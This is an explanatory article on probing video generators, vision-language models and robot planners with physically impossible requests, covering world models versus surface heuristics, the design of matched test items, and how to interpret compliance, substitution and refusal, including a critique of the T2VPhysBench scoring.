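# Probing multimodal models' world knowledge through physically impossible requests

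## What the test asks and which models take it

A physically impossible request is an instruction to produce, describe or carry out something that the laws of physics rule out. Researchers give these requests to AI systems that work with images, video or robot arms, and use the responses as evidence of whether a system represents how objects behave or has only learned how things usually look. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of test prompts for programs that turn text into video, includes a typical request that opens with "A glass sits on the table" and continues "and the wine in the glass has reversed gravity".

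A model can respond to this prompt in three ways. One is to comply by showing the wine lift off the bottom of the glass and leave through the top. Failed attempts also count as compliance, such as a clip in which the wine rises but smears on the way. The prompt gives a cause but leaves out the effects, including that the wine will end up on the ceiling and that the glass should stay where it is.

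A model can also replace the impossible scene with an ordinary one, with no notice of the change. Gu and colleagues report this for the wine prompt, where a generator returned a still image.

A model can also abstain by declining the request or saying that it is impossible to carry out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) define abstention for robots as "withholding execution" and include replies that ask for clarification. Video generators seldom have a way to abstain on physical grounds. OpenAI's safety documentation for the video generator Sora 2 describes a filter that blocks a prompt when a classifier flags it under the content rules, but a request for wine that falls upwards doesn't break those rules.

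### World models and surface heuristics

A world model is an internal representation of a scene's state and how it changes, which a system can use to predict what follows from a new situation or action. The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025). The term traditionally meant an explicit model of an environment that a planner can run forward, but more recent work also applies it more loosely to any internal representation that captures predictive regularities, as Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

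Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, break the notion into observation, state and dynamics. Observations are the raw input, such as video frames. The state *S*ₜ is a summary of the scene at time *t* that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. The dynamics are a rule *f* that gives the next state from the present one and an action *A*ₜ:

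*S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ)

In the wine glass example, the state would include the wine's position and the glass's shape, and the rule would include gravity. If the system reversed gravity for the wine and applied the rule repeatedly, the wine would leave the glass, even if the system's training data contained no example of this.

A surface heuristic is a rule based on appearance, wording or frequency in the training data that gives right answers without representing the physics. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its data more often had a ruler beside them. A similar rule for wine would be something like "for a wine glass on a table,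 draw a level red surface and keep it still". That rule is right for nearly every real clip of a wine glass on a table, so ordinary footage cannot show whether a model relies on it.

The two differ in situations unlike the training data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test for the difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Let φ(*x*) be the state of the world that an input *x* shows. A system that has learned the world model should give the same prediction for two inputs whenever φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′), however different they look, and should typically give different predictions when the states differ, however alike the inputs look. For example, a glass of wine filmed at noon and the same glass filmed by candlelight are in the same mechanical state. A glass tilted just short of spilling and one tilted just past that point are in different states, though a viewer could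 hardly tell the frames apart. To check for this pattern, Vafa and colleagues train a model on small new tasks and look at how it extrapolates.

Researchers at Harvard and MIT studied a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, Quanta Magazine reports. A system with a consistent street map could have found a way round. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to video, using events that are possible but rare, such as a row of toppling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Physically impossible requests go further, since no camera has ever recorded the events they describe, although animators and special-effects studios have made things that look like them.

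Motamed and colleagues describe a dispute over whether watching video could produce a world model. Proponents argue that predicting the next frame of a film well requires some grasp of how things move and fall, so training on prediction forces a system to acquire one. Sceptics answer that a child learns what dropping a cup does by dropping one, whereas a model that only sees clips cannot intervene and so struggles to tell causes from correlations. They add that reproducing common patterns is enough to make realistic footage. The proponents' most widely cited evidence comes from studies of the board game Othello, which Mitchell discusses in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. In these studies, a small network learned to predict legal moves, and researchers then searched its internal activations for a representation of the board.

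World models and surface heuristics are the ends of a range, so a clean verdict for either is unlikely. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that starts with a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes the forces can predict what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. The wine prompt is a question of this last kind.

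A system may also fall at different points on the scale for different kinds of physics, since a world model need not cover everything. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned a model that predicts only the quantities it needs for planning. Similarly, a video generator might accurately represent how blocks stack but rely on remembered splashes for liquids. It would then fail the wine prompt but pass one about blocks.

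### Four kinds of system

Researchers run these tests on four kinds of system, which differ in what a person can ask of them.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | A text prompt, an image or earlier frames | Video | To produce footage like the real clips that carry similar captions |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images or video, with text | Text | To produce the text that fits the pictures, and then to answer questions and follow instructions |
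| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images and an instruction | Robot movements | To copy recorded demonstrations of tasks |
| Video-prediction model without text output | Video | A prediction of a missing or later part of the video | To make that prediction accurate |

Video generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 and Runway's Gen-4.5 are the most natural subjects for a prompt like the wine glass because they can show the impossible event directly. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) counts them as a form of world modelling because coherent footage implicitly depends on the scene's dynamics. But it adds that most of them predict only what the camera would see and lack internal representations that people can interpret.

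A VLM can respond to the event only in words. A researcher may show it a video of wine rising and ask whether this could happen, or give it a photograph and an order. VLMs also serve as planners for robots, turning a picture and an instruction into a list of steps. Yeke and colleagues test them in that role with orders such as "Put the keyboard inside the cup". A VLA produces the movements themselves. If movements are its only output, it can abstain only by keeping the arm still, which looks much like a failure to start.

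A video-prediction model without text output can't be given a request. The usual example is Meta's V-JEPA, which takes in part of a video and predicts the rest in an internal code instead of pixels. Researchers therefore show it an impossible event and measure how far the event departs from the prediction, a number they call surprise. The categories comply, substitute and abstain don't apply here, but the question behind the test is the same. The four kinds of model also overlap. For example, NVIDIA built its Cosmos models to generate video, but *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them as a predictor.

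### Why imitation and instruction pull apart

A video generator learns to make footage that looks real and matches the prompt. These two goals almost never conflict in training, because the captions describe what the clips show, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues observe that when a generator shows an apple falling, it is unclear whether the physics of the scene or the prompt made it fall. A physically impossible request puts the two goals in conflict, because no clip can both match the prompt and obey physics.

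Probability makes the conflict plain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an ideal generator returns a given clip for a given prompt follows

*p*(clip | prompt) ∝ *p*(clip) × *p*(prompt | clip)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely such a clip is without the prompt. The second is how well the words fit the clip. Suppose training has made a still glass of wine a million times more likely than a rising column of wine. The words must then fit the rising wine more than a million times better for compliance to be more likely. Tilak, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *BRITE*, call the two outcomes "instruction dominance" and "prior dominance", and attribute the drift back to realistic scenes to training on internet-scale data. Many generators also have a guidance setting that in effect raises the second factor to a higher power. Turning it up can favour compliance without changing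 the network or any knowledge of physics it contains.

The prior is strong enough that people who want impossible footage have to write prompts that counteract it. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) includes a template for such prompts. It takes a description of a real clip, replaces the natural outcome with an invalid one, and includes an "Absolute Forcing Principle", which requires the prompt to present the impossible event as plain visual fact.

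Models also sometimes follow the prompt at the expense of physics when nobody wants them to. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes Sora 2's predecessors as "overoptimistic": if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop because the prompt called for a basket. That request was physically possible, unlike the wine-glass request. In its *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI promises both close adherence to the user's directions and videos "grounded in real-world dynamics". A model can deliver both on most prompts, but on the wine-glass prompt it has to give one up.

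Training may do little to teach vision-language models (VLMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs) to reject impossible requests. Training a VLM to follow instructions rewards helpful answers, and a plan looks more helpful than an objection. VLAs copy demonstrations of tasks that someone completed, which include few if any examples of a robot correctly doing nothing.

### Intuitive physics

Many of the tests use intuitive physics, the everyday expectations about objects that people hold without schooling. Four principles from research on infants recur in these tests, and Bordes and colleagues build their benchmark on them.

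- **Permanence:** objects go on existing when nobody can see them. If the camera turns away from a toy on a shelf and turns back, the toy should still be there.
- **Solidity:** objects take up space and do not pass through one another. A ball that rolls into a brick has to stop or change course.
- **Continuity:** objects move along unbroken paths. A ball that disappears behind one pillar cannot come out from behind a second pillar without crossing the gap between them.
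- **Unchanging shape:** objects keep their form. A cube that slides behind a screen should not emerge as a cone.

Bordes and colleagues call the last principle immutability, while *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) uses the terms shape and colour constancy and adds gravity, support, inertia and collision to the list. The wine prompt belongs under gravity. These principles are expectations about solid, everyday objects, and they have exceptions. For example, an ice cube left behind a screen for an hour will have melted.

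### Why simulators and robots need an answer

Builders of robots and self-driving cars want to train them in simulation because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that an agent can train entirely inside simulations generated by a learned model, as Zidan and colleagues recount, and companies now offer video generators for a similar purpose. *WorldBench* (2026) notes that the makers of these generators claim the output is physically accurate enough to serve as training data, and that hardly anyone has developed tests of this claim. A robot that practises in a simulator where cups sink through tables will learn to rely on cups doing so. The simulator also has to show failures accurately, because a robot can't learn about missing if every missed shot goes into the hoop. Once a robot is at work, people will give it orders it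 cannot carry out, usually by mistake, and a planner that accepts the order about the keyboard and the cup will make the arm attempt it.

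## Choosing requests that are impossible and not merely unusual

Some requests that test-makers label "impossible" break no law of physics. *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) collects video-generation prompts for scenes that defy physical, biological, geographical or social laws. Its social examples include a programmer who eats half a keyboard and a handshake between Albert Einstein and Donald Trump at the White House. A person could physically eat half a keyboard, and Einstein died when Trump was eight, so the two could have met.

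Other requests would fail under any physics. PsyPost's *What are children's beliefs about what is possible?* describes a study in which researchers asked 469 children aged 4 to 7 whether various events could happen in real life, a story or a dream. The events included walking through a brick wall, which physics forbids, and drawing a circle that is also a square, which logic forbids. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) use "inconceivable" for events such as baking a cake inside a sigh, where the words don't combine into anything a person could picture.

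| Kind of request | Example | Source of the example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary to physical law | Pour milk into a half-full glass without changing the level | Bai and colleagues | Physics |
| Improbable but possible | Wash your hair with detergent | Hu and colleagues | How the model handles rare events |
| Impossible in this scene or for this body | Tell whether an orange smells bad, using only a camera and a gripper | Yeke and colleagues | Knowledge of the scene or of the robot's own equipment |
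| Resting on a false premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | Yeke and colleagues | Perception of the scene |
| Contrary to biology or custom | Show a cat barking | Tilak and colleagues | Knowledge of animals or of society |
| Self-contradictory or inconceivable | Draw a circle that is also a square | PsyPost | Logic and the meaning of words |

Only the first kind tests physics directly, though the third sometimes does too. For example, the answer to a request to put a keyboard inside a cup depends on the sizes of two solid objects.

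A category's label doesn't always match the reason an event is impossible. Bai and colleagues file a person who flaps his arms and flies under biology, but he couldn't fly because his arms can't produce enough lift. Their horse that grows from four legs to eight violates the rules of anatomy and, unless the rest of its body shrinks, conservation of mass. If a generator gets the horse wrong, nobody can tell whether the difficulty was anatomy or conservation of mass.

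Some physical laws are about probability. Tilak and colleagues give shattered glass that reassembles itself as an example of altered time. The laws of motion would allow the pieces, and the air and floor around them, to retrace their paths. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, because energy has vastly more ways to spread out than to gather. In the simplest case, a gas in a box, the chance that all *N* molecules are in the left half at a given moment is 2⁻ᴺ. For 100 molecules that is about one in 10³⁰, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Test-makers can safely count such events as impossible.

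### Why a rare event is the right comparison

Real footage never shows wine rising out of its glass, and it very probably never shows anyone pouring wine into a tuba. A model that tracks only how often things occur would therefore treat the two alike. A system that represents liquids and containers would treat them differently, because the tuba would fill up with wine.

A test that compares impossible events with ordinary ones cannot distinguish impossibility from rarity, because frequency alone gives the right answer every time. A better test compares an impossible event with a possible one that is about as rare. If a video generator fails at both the rising wine and the tuba, it may just lack examples, but if it fails only at the rising wine, rarity is a poor explanation for the failure.

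### Where people draw the line

Young children tend to judge improbable events impossible, which is the mistake this comparison is meant to catch. *Denying the possible*, a research review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), describes a 2007 study in which the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children whether a person could do various things in real life. The children answered like adults about ordinary events, such as eating an apple, and about impossible ones, such as turning applesauce back into an apple, so those questions alone would not have revealed the mistake. But 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said that improbable events, such as owning a pet zebra or drinking onion juice, could not happen either. Eight-year-olds accepted more of the improbable events, though still far fewer than adults did.

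Other groups have replicated the finding many times, including in China and Iran. It doesn't seem to come from children misreading the question. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, asked 4- to 7-year-olds whether events could happen, whether they had ever happened and whether a statement about them could be true. For improbable events, the children mostly answered no to all three questions.

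Children do accept some unlikely outcomes. When they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that a blind draw could produce the red marble. Goulding and colleagues suggest that this is partly because children can see every possible outcome and don't have to imagine any. Toddlers also react strongly to apparently impossible events before they can discuss them. WBHM's *Impossible, you say?* describes an experiment in which toddlers received an object called a "blick" from a machine that seemed to contain none, and they usually remembered its name. So a subject may respond to an impossible event on one measure but fail to distinguish it from an improbable one on another.

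Adults do much better, but they still sometimes confuse improbable events with impossible ones. Hu and colleagues wrote 70 items, each with one opening and several endings. For example, "chilling a drink using" ends with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). They asked 149 people to sort the resulting phrases into these four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the last. The answers matched the researchers' labels in 96% of trials for probable events, 55% for improbable ones, 63% for impossible ones and 83% for inconceivable ones. Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories. People called an improbable event impossible in only 7% of trials and an impossible one improbable in 12%.

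Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Improbable events averaged 45.6, impossible ones 5.0, and inconceivable ones 4.2. The last two averages were statistically indistinguishable. People can therefore tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rate them as equally likely, so their categories must rest on more than rated likelihood.

### Where language models draw it

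A language model that predicts the next word gives every sentence a probability, which researchers can read off without asking the model a question. The score of a sentence is the sum of the scores of its words, each given the words before it:

log *p*(sentence) = Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used scores of this kind on five older models, including BERT and GPT-2. They swapped the nouns in sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop", which makes the event impossible while keeping every word. The models scored the possible version higher in 93% to 98% of pairs, and people's ratings favored it in every pair. For sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy", where the swap makes the event unlikely but still possible, the models scored the likelier version higher in only 74% to 84% of pairs, and people's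 ratings favored it in 95%.

This result doesn't establish that the models knew what was impossible, because the correct sentence in each pair described a typical event, and a model that tracked only typicality could have scored well. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pairing impossible events with possible but atypical ones. They also varied whether the last word was related to the topic of the sentence. Their test included 154 English pairs, with openings such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" followed by different endings. A model scored a point when it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

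| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8–42.6% |

In the last row, every model preferred the impossible sentence more than half the time. The word "medication" is associated with cures and diseases, and this association outweighed the fact that a medication cannot discover anything. In the middle rows, where both endings were related to the topic or neither was, the models stayed above chance, so they had learned something that correlates with possibility. The Mandarin results were similar, with scores between 22% and 50% on the hardest comparison.

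Scale did not help. Michaelov and colleagues followed the Pythia family of models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Between the start and end of training, the largest model's score rose from 44% to 100% on doctor against stamp but fell from 46% to 29% on guest against medication. These models date from 2024 or earlier and were trained only to predict text, not to answer questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current assistant would answer a direct question. The sentences also violate animacy, the requirement that buyers and discoverers be living things, which is closer to the inconceivable row of the taxonomy than to physics.

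Hu and colleagues used impossible items closer to physics, such as smashing a pumpkin with a leaf. They measured the surprise of an ending *c* after an opening *p* as −log *P*(*c* | *p*), averaged over the ending's tokens. In all five neural models they tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion, average surprise rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how common each ending is. A simpler model, which only counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, showed no reliable difference between the four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which words follow which. The researchers also followed a separate model, OLMo-7B, through its training. It learned to separate improbable from impossible events later than impossible from inconceivable ones. This loosely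 resembles children's development, in which the distinction between improbable and impossible also appears late.

The two studies are compatible. An average over 70 items can show a clear step even when individual items overlap, and surprise did vary widely among the impossible items in this study. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* deliberately used pairs where relatedness favours the wrong answer. Language models of that period distinguished impossible events from improbable ones, but surface heuristics could easily override the distinction. A test of video or images therefore has to control both how rare an event is and how closely its elements are related.

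### Writing a usable item

The first requirement is that the event be impossible, which is hard to ensure because some events that seem impossible can happen. Absorption refrigerators, common in caravans, can run on a gas flame, so "chilling a drink using fire" is possible. A cake could bake inside an unplugged freezer with a heater in it. Trying items on people first, as Hu and colleagues did, catches some of these cases, but not the ones that few people know about.

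The violation also has to be visible. Bai and colleagues removed prompts about things a video cannot show. Tilak and colleagues dropped a prompt in which honey takes hours to fall onto toast, because no generator produces a clip that long. They also dropped a prompt about a dog that speaks English in a "natural" voice, because viewers would disagree about what counts as natural.

The request should also unfold over time. Bai and colleagues asked 15 people from different fields for scenes that look reasonable in a still picture but become unreasonable in motion. A cat with wings fails this rule. A generator can draw one by combining two familiar images, without representing how anything changes from one moment to the next. Milk that pours into a glass without raising the level meets the rule, because each frame looks ordinary and only the sequence is wrong. The contributors took 31 minutes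 on average to fill in the questionnaire, which prohibited the use of language models.

Each item should break only one law. Tilak and colleagues rejected a cat that barks while the scene remains frozen, because barking requires movement and a frozen scene has none. If a generator had failed on this prompt, nobody could have told whether the bark or the freeze caused the failure. Similarly, the two prompts in a matched pair should differ only in whether the request is possible. Anyone who expands the prompts, as Bai and colleagues did with GPT-4o to suit video generators, has to add the same detail to both.

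Even among events that break the same physical law, some seem more impossible than others. Goulding and colleagues report that adults judge a spell to levitate a bowling ball as harder than one to levitate a basketball, though both are equally impossible. A benchmark of requests to show levitating basketballs may therefore be easier than one with bowling balls.

### Film effects and cartoons

Video collections from the internet almost certainly include many impossible events from films and cartoons, such as levitating wizards, people who walk through walls and characters who run off a cliff and hang in the air. A generator asked for a floating man can imitate these scenes, so its compliance is weak evidence that it represents gravity or what would follow from suspending it.

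Bai and colleagues include a category of magical effects, such as a torch beam that shatters a glass and a man who reaches through a mirror to his own reflection. These are reasonable tests of whether a generator follows unusual instructions, but poor tests of physics, because fantasy and science fiction have used similar effects for decades. Convention also influences children's judgments. Goulding and colleagues report that 4- to 6-year-olds deny that many impossible events could happen even in a story or a dream, but mostly accept those that are typical of stories and dreams.

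Real footage can also give a generator examples of seemingly impossible events to copy. A glass that reassembles itself looks just like a reversed clip of one breaking. Astronauts have filmed globes of water drifting through the International Space Station, so a generator can copy that footage when a prompt asks for a floating drink. The safest violations are ones that no director would bother to film and that don't appear when ordinary footage is reversed.

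### One request in four versions

A two-pan balance meets most of these conditions. Changing one word makes the ordinary request improbable, and changing another makes it impossible.

| | Familiar object | Unlikely object |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A child puts a melon on one pan of a balance, and the loaded pan sinks. | A child puts a trumpet on one pan of a balance, and the loaded pan sinks. |
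| Impossible | A child puts a melon on one pan of a balance, and the empty pan sinks. | A child puts a trumpet on one pan of a balance, and the empty pan sinks. |

The opening frames look ordinary in all four versions. The violation happens visibly as the pans move, and it concerns only how weight acts on a lever. Reversing ordinary footage would not help the generator produce it, because a clip of a child lifting the melon off, played backwards, shows the loaded pan sinking as normal. "Loaded" and "empty" both suit a sentence about a balance, so word relatedness is little help in identifying the impossible version. They also work better than "left" and "right", since a generator that confuses left with right could produce the impossible clip by accident.

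The child could still make the empty pan sink by pressing on it, so it helps to ask for both hands to stay in view and off the balance. The trumpet is also an imperfect control, because somebody has probably weighed one on camera, whereas nobody has filmed an empty pan sinking against a melon without a trick. Replacing the trumpet with a stranger object would make the control closer in rarity to the impossible request.

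## What it means when a model complies, substitutes or refuses

Suppose a video generator receives the balance prompt and returns a clip in which the empty pan sinks. Cognitive scientists would call the clip a performance and ask what competence lies behind it. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows on one occasion, a distinction they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who cheats and succeeds without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics and fails. It adds that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against inferring competence from success, rather than inferring a lack of competence from failure. Researchers can easily make either mistake when they interpret a model's response to a physically impossible request.

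### Three responses and their rival explanations

A generator could comply with the balance prompt by using a world model to represent how weight turns the beam and then reversing the rule. But the prompt already states the outcome, so a generator could also use surface heuristics to draw what the sentence describes, an empty pan moving down, without working anything out.

Compliance can also be accidental, because generators break physical laws even when nobody asks them to. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) timed dropped balls in clips from five generators, including Google's Veo 3, and the balls landed late in all five. If a tester had asked these generators for a ball that falls too slowly, they would have appeared to comply. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) requested different values of gravity, bounciness and other quantities from three open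 generators and measured the values in the resulting clips. In two of the three, the measured value depended on the sampling seed, the random number that starts each generation, and not on the request. A clip from one seed could therefore match the request by chance, while a clip from another seed might not.

Substitution also has two published explanations. Gu and colleagues took the still glass of wine as a sign that generators prioritize mimicking their training data over understanding physics. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, attribute similar failures by ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to its relatively strong physical priors. In one test, they requested a dry gym floor on which each bounce sounds like a splash. Seedance covered the floor with a thin layer of water, which made the splash physically reasonable. The clip could reflect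 knowledge of what causes splashes, or just an association between splashing sounds and wet surfaces, if the two usually occur together in the training videos.

Abstention is no easier to interpret. A robot planner that represents the sizes of a keyboard and a cup could decline to put the keyboard in the cup because it won't fit. Another planner could decline because the order is unlike anything in its training data, or because safety training has made it more likely to refuse odd requests. A planner that declined everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible orders, so robot tests also need feasible tasks. Failure to abstain is ambiguous too, because training to be helpful can lead a model to write a plan for a task it would call impossible if asked. A stated reason such as "The keyboard is wider than the cup" is better evidence than "I can't do that", although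 a VLM could produce either sentence from the wording of the order without using the picture.

Whether a model complies, substitutes or refuses depends on more than its knowledge of physics. To comply, it has to follow the instruction and be able to render the result. In the test by Tilak and colleagues, five generators averaged 0.90 on the requested people and objects but only 0.59 on the requested actions. Training also affects how readily a model helps or refuses. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if, in suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model that substitutes or refuses may not have tried in this sense, and a single compliant clip doesn't show that it would succeed reliably.

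### T2VPhysBench and its two readings

*T2VPhysBench* (2025) drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of response. It tested ten text-to-video generators released between 2023 and 2025, including OpenAI's first Sora and Alibaba's Wan 2.1, so its scores are now history. The prompts cover twelve laws in three groups:

- **Newton's principles:** the three laws of motion and universal gravitation.
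- **Conservation principles:** energy, mass, linear momentum and angular momentum.
- **Phenomenon principles:** Hooke's law for springs, Snell's law of refraction, the law of reflection and Bernoulli's principle.

Each law has seven prompts, which makes 84 per generator. Three raters scored each clip 0 if it failed to show the intended physical behaviour, 0.25 if it clearly violated the law, 0.5 if it was largely correct with minor inaccuracies, and 1 if it fully conformed to the law. The researchers then replaced the prompts with counterfactual versions that describe impossible events, and used the same scale.

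The abstract reports that the generators often break physical rules when instructed to, and the conclusion treats this as evidence of memorised patterns. The results section, however, argues that a model with genuine physical reasoning should be able to show a violation on request, and concludes from the low scores that the generators cannot understand impossible physics. The paper therefore treats both compliance and failure to comply as signs of pattern matching. If both interpretations are right, no result could have been evidence of physical reasoning.

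The scores cannot settle which reading is correct. Averaged over the ten generators, they are:

| Group of laws | Ordinary prompts | Counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's principles | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Conservation principles | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Phenomenon principles | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Overall | 0.31 | 0.34 |

A high score on a counterfactual prompt could mean either that the clip obeyed the law or that it broke the law as the prompt asked. Taken literally, the scale gives 1 to a clip that obeys the law and 0.25 to one that breaks it. But the raters may have treated the violation as the intended behaviour and given 1 to a clip that shows it.

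The two interpretations imply very different amounts of compliance. Suppose every clip either obeys the law perfectly or breaks it exactly as requested. On the literal interpretation, an average of 0.34 would mean that about 88% of the clips broke the law, since 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. On the other interpretation, which gives 0 to a clip that ignores the request, 34% would have broken it.

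The second interpretation is more plausible. According to the results section, Kling, which scored 0.00 on the counterfactual phenomenon prompts, failed all of them. The conservation scores also make more sense this way. If raters still gave points for obeying the law, the scores would mean that the generators obeyed conservation about twice as well when asked to violate it. If raters gave points for the violation, generators that lose mass and energy anyway would have scored some by accident. But the scoring protocol doesn't specify which interpretation the raters used. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by writing separate statements for impossible prompts, so when a prompt asks for thunder before lightning, the raters check that the thunder comes first.

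In *T2VPhysBench*, Wan 2.1 was the best generator on ordinary prompts but fell into the bottom half on counterfactual ones, where Stable Video Diffusion rose from last place to match it. The paper concludes from these reversals that good scores on ordinary prompts came from surface patterns. Average scores on the two kinds of prompt are almost uncorrelated across the ten generators (about −0.07), which fits that conclusion but would also be expected if obeying physics and following strange instructions were separate skills.

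Noise is another possible explanation. All 30 group scores on the counterfactual prompts are multiples of 1/16 after rounding, as an average of four ratings would be. Twenty-eight prompts with three raters each would normally give much finer steps. The generators may also have received different requests, because some services rewrite prompts. ByteDance's Dreamina, for example, enhances them with the language model DeepSeek-R1.

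### How far one response moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a response deserves. Let *W* be the hypothesis that the generator relies on a world model for the physics in question, and *H* the hypothesis that it relies on surface heuristics. Then

odds of *W* after the response = odds of *W* before × *P*(response | *W*) / *P*(response | *H*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When it is 1, the response is equally likely under both hypotheses and is not evidence for either.

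Suppose compliance takes three steps, with probabilities made up for illustration. The generator has to follow the instruction despite its prior (0.5), render the scene without garbling it (0.8), and show the right event. A world model always gets the event right, while heuristics get it right 75% of the time because the prompt describes it.

- *P*(compliance | *W*) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.40
- *P*(compliance | *H*) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30

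Either a success or a failure is only weak evidence about whether the model has a world model. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.40 / 0.30, or about 1.33, so someone who began with even odds would raise the probability of a world model from 50% to 57%. For a failure, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86, and the probability would fall from 50% to 46%.

Adding prompts helps less than one might expect. Ten successes would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 18 if they were independent, but they aren't, because a generator that is unusually good at following instructions will comply with most of the prompts under either hypothesis.

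The example also shows that the test can be improved by first using other clips to establish that the generator renders balances well and follows unusual instructions. The chances of these two steps succeeding are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel out of the ratio for a success but not for a failure. If the other clips raise our estimate of the combined chance from 0.4 to 0.9, a failure has a probability of 0.10 under *W* and 0.325 under *H*. The ratio is then 0.31, and a failure lowers the probability of a world model from 50% to 24%.

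The ratio for a success remains 1.33 however good the generator is at these steps. To raise it, the tester has to lower the 75% by asking for something that heuristics seldom get right.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) extends this reasoning to many tasks. It describes how much each task requires of several capabilities, then infers a system's capabilities and biases from its pattern of successes and failures. Systems with similar overall scores can have very different profiles. A benchmark of impossible requests that reports a single average would hide these differences.

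### Possible and impossible, with and without the outcome

A four-cell comparison varies two things separately: whether the event is possible, and whether the prompt describes its outcome.

| | Outcome left out | Outcome stated |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Gravity pulls down in this kitchen. A hand lets go of an apple in mid-air. | Gravity pulls down in this kitchen. A hand lets go of an apple in mid-air, and it hits the floor. |
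| Impossible | Gravity pulls up in this kitchen. A hand lets go of an apple in mid-air. | Gravity pulls up in this kitchen. A hand lets go of an apple in mid-air, and it hits the ceiling. |

The possible row checks whether the generator can do the task at all. If it can't show an apple falling, its failure to show one rising is no evidence about its knowledge of gravity. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for such obstacles, which are unrelated to the capacity under study, such as a child's failure to understand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that task demands can make less capable models look worse than they are. Cui and colleagues apply similar logic when they decline to interpret open-source generators' scores on impossible prompts, because these generators often fail to produce the requested objects and sounds.

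A rare event, such as the trumpet on the balance, is a better check than a falling apple because it also tests whether the generator follows unusual instructions. Each version needs several seeds, given what Khanbayov and Kurban found.

The four scores are more informative together than separately. A generator that fails all four versions can't render the scene. One that passes both possible versions and fails both impossible ones may have a strong prior, or may not follow unusual instructions. If it fails only when the prompt leaves out the impossible outcome, it is probably drawing only what the words describe. If it passes all four, it has either derived the rising apple from the altered law or learned to associate phrases about reversed gravity with floating objects.

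A single number can summarise how much the generator depends on the description:

*D* = (impossible, stated − impossible, left out) − (possible, stated − possible, left out)

Suppose a generator succeeds at the impossible event in 70% of clips when the prompt states the outcome and in 10% when it doesn't. For the possible event, the rates are 90% and 85%. Then *D* is (70 − 10) − (90 − 85) = 55 percentage points. Stating the outcome helps a lot with the impossible event but makes little difference for the possible one, where the generator can rely on its prior.

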